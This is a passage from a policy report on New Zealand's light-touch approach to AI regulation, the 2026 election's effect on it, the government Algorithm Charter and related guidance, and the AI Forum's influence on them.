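### The case for stronger rules

In the same Cabinet paper, the Privacy Commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not need AI-specific regulation at that stage, but objected that the strategy covered the benefits of AI well and neglected the risks. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, New Zealanders were the least likely to have a high acceptance of AI, and four in five did not consider current regulation adequate. The Commissioner had seen no analysis of where existing rules worked and where they fell short, and suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step.

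This comment is awkward for the government because it is based on the light-touch premise. Relying on existing law works only if that law is good enough, and the Commissioner said it had known gaps.

The government replied in MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, part of the published strategy. MBIE treated regulatory uncertainty as something some businesses "perceive", and proposed a stable, principles-based policy to address it. That may help companies that fear new rules, but it does little for people who think the current rules are too weak. The Forum does not appear to have responded to the Commissioner's comment, although its later phrase "high-use, low-trust" describes much the same problem.

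In August 2025 more than twenty AI experts signed an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins. They called for risk-based regulation and a national oversight body. Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* collected comments from the authors and some of the signatories. Chris McGavin, who wrote the letter with Lensen and the law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway, explained that a spell checker would face few requirements and a facial recognition tool many more. He argued that the lack of regulatory certainty had probably held back innovation more than it had helped. (He and Lensen run an AI company together.)

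Mudgway gave the most concrete example of a gap: sexual deepfakes. The offence of intimate visual recording requires the victim to be in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy, but a deepfake is synthetic, so there is no such place. The Harmful Digital Communications Act can deal with some abusive material after the fact, but it is poorly suited to tools that automate abuse and spread it across hundreds of accounts.

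The signatories differed on what law they wanted. Lensen thought the EU's AI Act was a good starting point but more complex than New Zealand needed. McGavin would accept either a standalone act or changes to existing law. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, opposed a "home-grown 'AI Act'" that tried to govern how multinational companies develop their systems. Knott wanted a national body to coordinate law on how people use AI in New Zealand and to represent the country in international work on AI safety.

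The government can fairly answer that it has never ruled out amending particular laws, and that the gap in deepfake law that Mudgway raised needs a narrow amendment. That answer is weaker for broader problems. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found in July 2026 that existing law could deal with poor security or excessive data collection but was less adequate for opaque models, bias and accountability.

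The Forum doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the letter. Its health group had asked for some of the same things a year earlier, including regulation that took account of risk and mandatory transparency, but only for healthcare.

Labour announced its own plan on 9 September 2026, the second day of the Forum's annual summit. According to RNZ, the party would set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, using existing resources, to coordinate policy and develop standards. A senior minister would be responsible for AI. Labour would also look for gaps in the law, ban non-consensual deepfake pornography and develop a framework that would let creators control and charge for the use of their work.

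Labour (2026) also proposed a wider mandate for the online safety regulator that the government was planning for its under-16 social media ban. Labour would expand the AI Expert Advisory Panel to include lawyers, unions, small businesses, the arts and iwi, and have it report directly to ministers.

Labour's plan proposed coordination and targeted changes, and was much more limited than an EU-style AI Act. Hipkins said that following Australia's approach would give businesses and creators more certainty. Davidson, the party's technology spokesperson, could not say what the plan would cost. The Forum doesn't appear to have endorsed or criticised it.

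### After the election

Labour will not be able to carry out the plan. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58 of the 130 seats in the November election, according to the final results (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Even with the centrist Opportunity Party's seven seats, they would be one short of a majority.

The governing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 seats, also one short of a majority. Luxon would need Opportunity's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). He had promised not to work with Opportunity, but opened talks after the final count. A government was unlikely before the new year, according to Oliver's *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (2026).

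The light-touch approach will probably survive, because the parties that adopted it are best placed to lead the next government. But they cannot pass or repeal a contested AI law without votes from other parties. Chapman (2026) noted in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* that the policies of ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity contradict each other on several points, so even a modest bill could be hard to agree on.

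An Office of AI looks unlikely in the near future unless another party takes up the idea. The online safety regulator looks more likely because National had already proposed a narrower version. The new government's first real decision on AI law may be on copyright, and the commerce minister's report is due by the end of March.

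## How has the Forum's work entered the Algorithm Charter and official AI guidance?

The Algorithm Charter lists the Forum's principles as related work, and people who helped write those principles later worked on official guidance. There is little sign that the Forum changed what the Charter requires of agencies.

### How the Charter came about

In 2018 the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) and the Government Chief Data Steward, who leads the public service's work on data, reviewed how 14 agencies used algorithms in decisions about people. The agencies had safeguards, but these were inconsistent, according to Stats NZ's *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020).

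Officials considered a mandatory action plan, a voluntary charter and a programme to improve ethics among government data analysts. In June 2019 ministers backed the charter and the ethics programme. They also agreed that the work could eventually lead to regulation of public and private algorithms, according to Stats NZ's *Responding to feedback on the Algorithm Charter* (2019).

Stats NZ's October draft, *Algorithm Charter* (2019), covered only "operational algorithms", those that materially inform decisions with a significant impact on people. Stats NZ received 34 submissions on the draft, 12 from individuals and 22 from organisations, according to data.govt.nz's *Consultation and submissions summary*. Most supported a charter, and a common request was that it cover all algorithms.

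When Stats NZ proposed a wider scope for the Algorithm Charter in February 2020, some agencies, including heavy users of data, said they would not sign it, according to Stats NZ's *Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter* (2020). The compromise let each agency decide how far the Charter applied, based on risk.

The final version is in Stats NZ's *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020), a July briefing to the minister. Agencies that sign make six commitments:

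- **Transparency:** explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
- **Partnership:** embed a te ao Māori perspective, consistent with the principles of the Treaty.
- **People:** consult those whom the algorithms affect.
- **Data:** understand the data's limitations and manage bias.
- **Privacy, ethics and human rights:** have peers regularly review algorithms for unintended consequences.
- **Human oversight:** name a contact person, offer a way to challenge decisions and explain the role of humans in them.

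An agency uses a risk matrix to decide whether to apply the Charter. The matrix rates the likelihood of harm as improbable, occasional or probable, and the impact as low, moderate or high. The agency "could" apply the Charter if the overall risk is low, "should" if it is moderate, and "must" if it is high. The data.govt.nz website now lists 29 signatories.

### What the Forum and Te Mana Raraunga wanted

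The Forum called the draft charter "an important step" towards fair and transparent use of algorithms. In the notice for its submission, *Algorithm Charter*, it also offered to help with later work.

Both the Forum and Microsoft thought a charter about algorithms alone was too narrow. An "Artificial Intelligence Charter" could cover whole AI systems, including the part people play in using them. data.govt.nz summarised the two submissions together on this point, so it is unclear who suggested that title.

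Stats NZ kept the old title, but the text moved closer to the Forum's position. In February's revised draft, Stats NZ wrote that the Charter could not fully address AI or Māori data sovereignty, but by July it had removed AI from that sentence. The final Charter has no technical definition of an algorithm, and it lists neural networks and machine learning among the tools the term can include. An AI system therefore falls within the Charter if the decisions it informs are risky enough.

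Stats NZ described the new approach as a response to concerns about scope from the public and agencies. It did not single out any submitter, so there is little basis for crediting the Forum with the change.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network of more than 100 researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, had a more basic objection. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* argued that a voluntary charter was "unlikely to provide the necessary protections and safeguards for Māori". The network wanted regulation with accountability and redress, and Māori governance of data at all levels. It also asked what embedding a te ao Māori perspective meant, and how anyone would monitor it.

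Stats NZ partly addressed these points. It tied the te ao Māori commitment to the Treaty, strengthened the wording on consultation and required agencies to provide a channel for appeals. But it left Māori data sovereignty for separate work and did not set up an enforcement body, so the Charter remained the kind of instrument that Te Mana Raraunga had said would fail. Stats NZ reasoned that chief executives were already accountable for their agencies' decisions, and that the Ombudsman and the Privacy Commissioner could investigate complaints.

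### The Trustworthy AI principles

The Forum published its own principles in March 2020, between the Charter's revised draft and its launch. The AI Forum's *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* (2020) is aimed at anyone who designs, develops or uses AI, in business or government. Its five principles overlap with the Charter:

| Forum principle | What it asks for | Closest Charter commitment |
|---|---|---|
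| Fairness and justice | Respect for the law, human rights, Māori rights under Te Tiriti and democratic values; no unjust discrimination | Partnership; data; privacy, ethics and human rights |
| Reliability, security and privacy | Accurate, secure systems that protect privacy throughout their life | Data; privacy, ethics and human rights |
| Transparency | Systems that people can trace, audit and generally explain, so that they can challenge outcomes | Transparency; human oversight |
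| Human oversight and accountability | Suitable human oversight, and no use of potentially harmful technology until it is clear who is accountable and liable | Human oversight, but nothing on liability |
| Wellbeing | AI that benefits people and the environment, where appropriate | Partnership, which mentions "clear public benefit" |

The Charter's commitment to consult the people affected has no real counterpart in the Forum's principles.

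The Forum's principles overlap with the Charter's commitments but probably did not influence them. Stats NZ had written all six commitments, in almost their final wording, by 13 February 2020, and the Forum did not publish its principles until March. Stats NZ might have seen an early copy, but a simpler explanation for the overlap is that similar ideas were circulating widely. The Forum drew on principles from the OECD, the European Commission, Montréal and Singapore.

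The Charter mentions the Forum's principles only once, by title, in a list under the heading "Foundations". That section describes the Charter as part of a wider ecosystem that "works together with existing tools, networks and research". The list had four entries in July 2020, including a study by the Law Foundation and Otago University, and the government has since added two more. Agencies that sign the Charter do not promise to follow the Forum's principles.

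The AI Forum also acknowledged that ethical principles like its own might fill gaps in the law but were no substitute for "democratically-mandated rules backed up by the force of law". This position is firmer than its 2024 call for "appropriate guardrails", and closer to Te Mana Raraunga's than the Forum's welcome of the Charter might suggest.

In its November 2021 submission on the Digital Strategy, AI Forum NZ asked for the Charter's work to extend to the private sector "to really have an impact for NZ". It did not say whether companies should sign voluntarily or face legal duties. The request seems to have had no effect. The independent review of the Charter, published a month later, had terms of reference that excluded the question, and every signatory is still a public body.

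### An example: ranking benefit claims

Suppose an agency that has signed the Charter plans to use an algorithm to rank benefit claims so that staff review the most doubtful first. If the ranking is poor, people with genuine claims may face delays or intrusive checks, and some groups may face more of them than others.

Under the risk matrix, the agency would probably rate the impact as high, because people depend on the money. If it also expected occasional mistakes, it would have good reason to rate the overall risk as high, and the Charter "must" then apply. But the agency could also settle on a lower rating by arguing that staff make the final decision.

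Stats NZ has since replaced the matrix with a short questionnaire, the Algorithm Threshold Assessment, although the Charter's web page still shows the matrix. According to Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, an agency asks whether the algorithm is likely to inform decisions with a "material impact" on people, such as their access to services. It also asks about sensitive personal information and AI. If the agency answers "yes" or "unsure" to any question, it should do a full Algorithm Impact Assessment.

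The guide's examples of a "yes" include a machine learning score that helps a department decide who is eligible for benefits. Ranking claims for review is less directly tied to that decision, but it affects whose payments are questioned, so it should also lead to a full assessment.

The agency then works through a 12-part questionnaire, ideally with lawyers, privacy staff, data scientists and experts in Māori data. It would explain how staff now choose claims for review, whether a less risky method would work, who might be harmed and how it will test for bias. The agency summarises the risks in a report for senior decision-makers, who decide whether to go ahead. To meet the Charter's commitments, it would also consult claimants, publish a plain explanation and give people a way to challenge decisions.

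Stats NZ lists six sources of support for agencies doing this work, and the Forum is the only one from outside government. The entry describes the Forum in nearly the same words as the Forum's own submissions. It also mentions an AI governance toolkit that the Forum's working group was producing. The Forum has no role in approving or checking assessments.

Frith Tweedie, of the consultancy Simply Privacy, is a stronger link between the Forum and the guidance. She created the assessment and wrote the guide. In 2020 she had co-led the group that wrote the Forum's principles, and she sat on the Forum's Executive Council. Ali Knott of Victoria University commented on both documents. The Forum's ideas could have reached the guidance through them, but Stats NZ might have approached both for their expertise alone.

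All of these steps are voluntary. Stats NZ tells agencies they can adopt all or part of the documents to suit their needs. Nobody outside an agency has to check its risk rating, and agencies face no penalty for skipping the assessment.

The binding duties come from ordinary law. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, point to the Official Information Act, which gives people a right to the reasons for decisions and recommendations that affect them. An approximate explanation put together afterwards does not satisfy that right, so an agency that relied on a ranking its staff could not explain would be taking a legal risk. The agency must also comply with privacy and human rights law. But a claimant can use the right to reasons only after a decision, and may never learn that an algorithm played a part in it.

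### Have agencies kept their commitments?

The first independent evidence came from Taylor Fry's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). The consultancy interviewed 25 agencies and experts, surveyed other agencies and studied their documents. It found almost universal support for the Charter and some changes, with agencies listing their algorithms, setting up ethics committees and questioning suppliers more closely. No agency said the Charter was stifling innovation, but one sophisticated user of algorithms had not signed because it feared the cost of complying.

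Most signatories still had much to do to implement the Charter. Few had applied the commitments to specific algorithms, and many did not know how to put the partnership commitment into practice, which supports Te Mana Raraunga's complaint about vague wording. Most agencies found the risk matrix too simple. Some thought it was easy to "game", and some believed that another agency had underestimated the risk of one of its key algorithms. Taylor Fry suggested considering an oversight body, a public register of algorithms and a more detailed risk tool.

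Agencies have considerable discretion. Te Whatu Ora, the national health agency, chose its own definition of an algorithm and concluded that it did not use algorithms to make operational health decisions directly. It does use tools to help prioritise patients, but considers the risk low because clinicians are responsible for the decisions. This argument is reasonable, but experts told Taylor Fry that people can become complacent and rely too much on automated advice.

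By early 2026, progress was still patchy. Bocacao and colleagues sorted its suggestions into seven groups and judged that the government had completed two: better risk tools, which Stats NZ released in December 2023, and a network in which agencies share their experience. They found partial progress on Māori partnership and technical guidance, mostly through the work of others. There was no oversight body or register, though the GCDO has promised a register by 2027.

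They also found that no agency had published a completed Algorithm Impact Assessment. Agencies may have completed some without publishing them, since New Zealand doesn't require publication. Canada requires its federal agencies to publish theirs.

In December 2025 the researchers searched signatories' websites and found only one agency-wide list of algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice. They may have missed some, since Taylor Fry had reported that the police also published a list. Official surveys also have gaps. According to a web chapter of the researchers' paper, *Guidance must acknowledge different requirements across different use cases*, Stats NZ reported only one use of AI in a 2024 survey, although it had used machine learning for migration statistics since 2018. Stats NZ runs the Charter, so if it left out a well-known example, other agencies' survey returns are probably incomplete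 too.

### The 2025 guidance

In early 2025 the GCDO issued a Public Service AI Framework and updated guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. The framework sets out a vision, principles and a programme of work, and the guidance gives more practical advice.

Bocacao and colleagues think each is useful but that the three fit together badly. The generative AI guidance follows the OECD's principles instead of the framework's adapted version, makes too little use of the Charter and does not mention the Treaty. An agency therefore has to reconcile two sets of advice from the GCDO with a third from Stats NZ.

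There doesn't appear to be any public evidence that the Forum contributed to the framework or the generative AI guidance. Both resemble the Forum's 2020 principles in places, but all three draw on the OECD's work.

The Forum's link to the GCDO's expert advisory panel is clearer. The GCDO appointed the panel on 30 June 2025, according to Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*. Michael Witbrock, of the Forum's council, was already a member when Tweedie joined. The panel can advise on responsible use of AI but has no oversight powers, so it does not fill the gap the 2021 review identified.

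MBIE published its voluntary *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* alongside the national strategy in July 2025. It takes a business through its reasons for using AI, its existing safeguards and the issues particular to an AI system. Bocacao and colleagues think it is better on training data, copyright and Māori data than the public service's guidance, and want government agencies to use it too.

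The Forum says this guidance refers to its AI governance website, which offers free tools for organisations. Buddle Findlay's summary of the guidance does not mention the website, but the summary is short. The Forum's claim is plausible because MBIE had recommended the same website in its May draft of the strategy. Such a reference would direct businesses to the Forum's tools, but would not show that the Forum helped write the guidance.

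### MBIE's abandoned AI policy

While MBIE was advising businesses on responsible AI, it was working on an AI policy for its own staff. It dropped the policy in March 2026, according to *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026), which draws on documents released under the Official Information Act.

An internal AI council had called for the policy in about May 2025, and staff from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on it. In a consultation over the summer, staff and their union made almost 90 submissions, which raised concerns about risk assessment, training and the lack of attention to Māori data sovereignty and Te Tiriti. MBIE then decided to "normalise" AI and manage it through existing technology oversight, but did not tell staff that it had abandoned the policy.

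In the same month, seven people at MBIE tried using Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. It saved time, but its drafts included made-up information, and most reviewers accepted the first draft or changed little. The assessment of the trial, a joint study with Victoria University, recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within one to two years. MBIE told Pennington that the recommendation was not its own, and did not say whether it had accepted it. MBIE has since begun testing AI agents, which work more autonomously, on the same correspondence.

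MBIE's decision may be defensible, since a separate AI policy can duplicate rules on privacy and security. But Bocacao and colleagues argue that guidance takes effect mainly through agencies' own policies, which tell staff what to do and who is responsible. MBIE has signed the Charter, but the Charter doesn't require such a policy. The letters might not need an impact assessment either. Stats NZ exempts low-risk tasks such as help with an email, but expects a full assessment where errors could significantly affect people. A minister's reply could fit either category, and MBIE itself would decide which.
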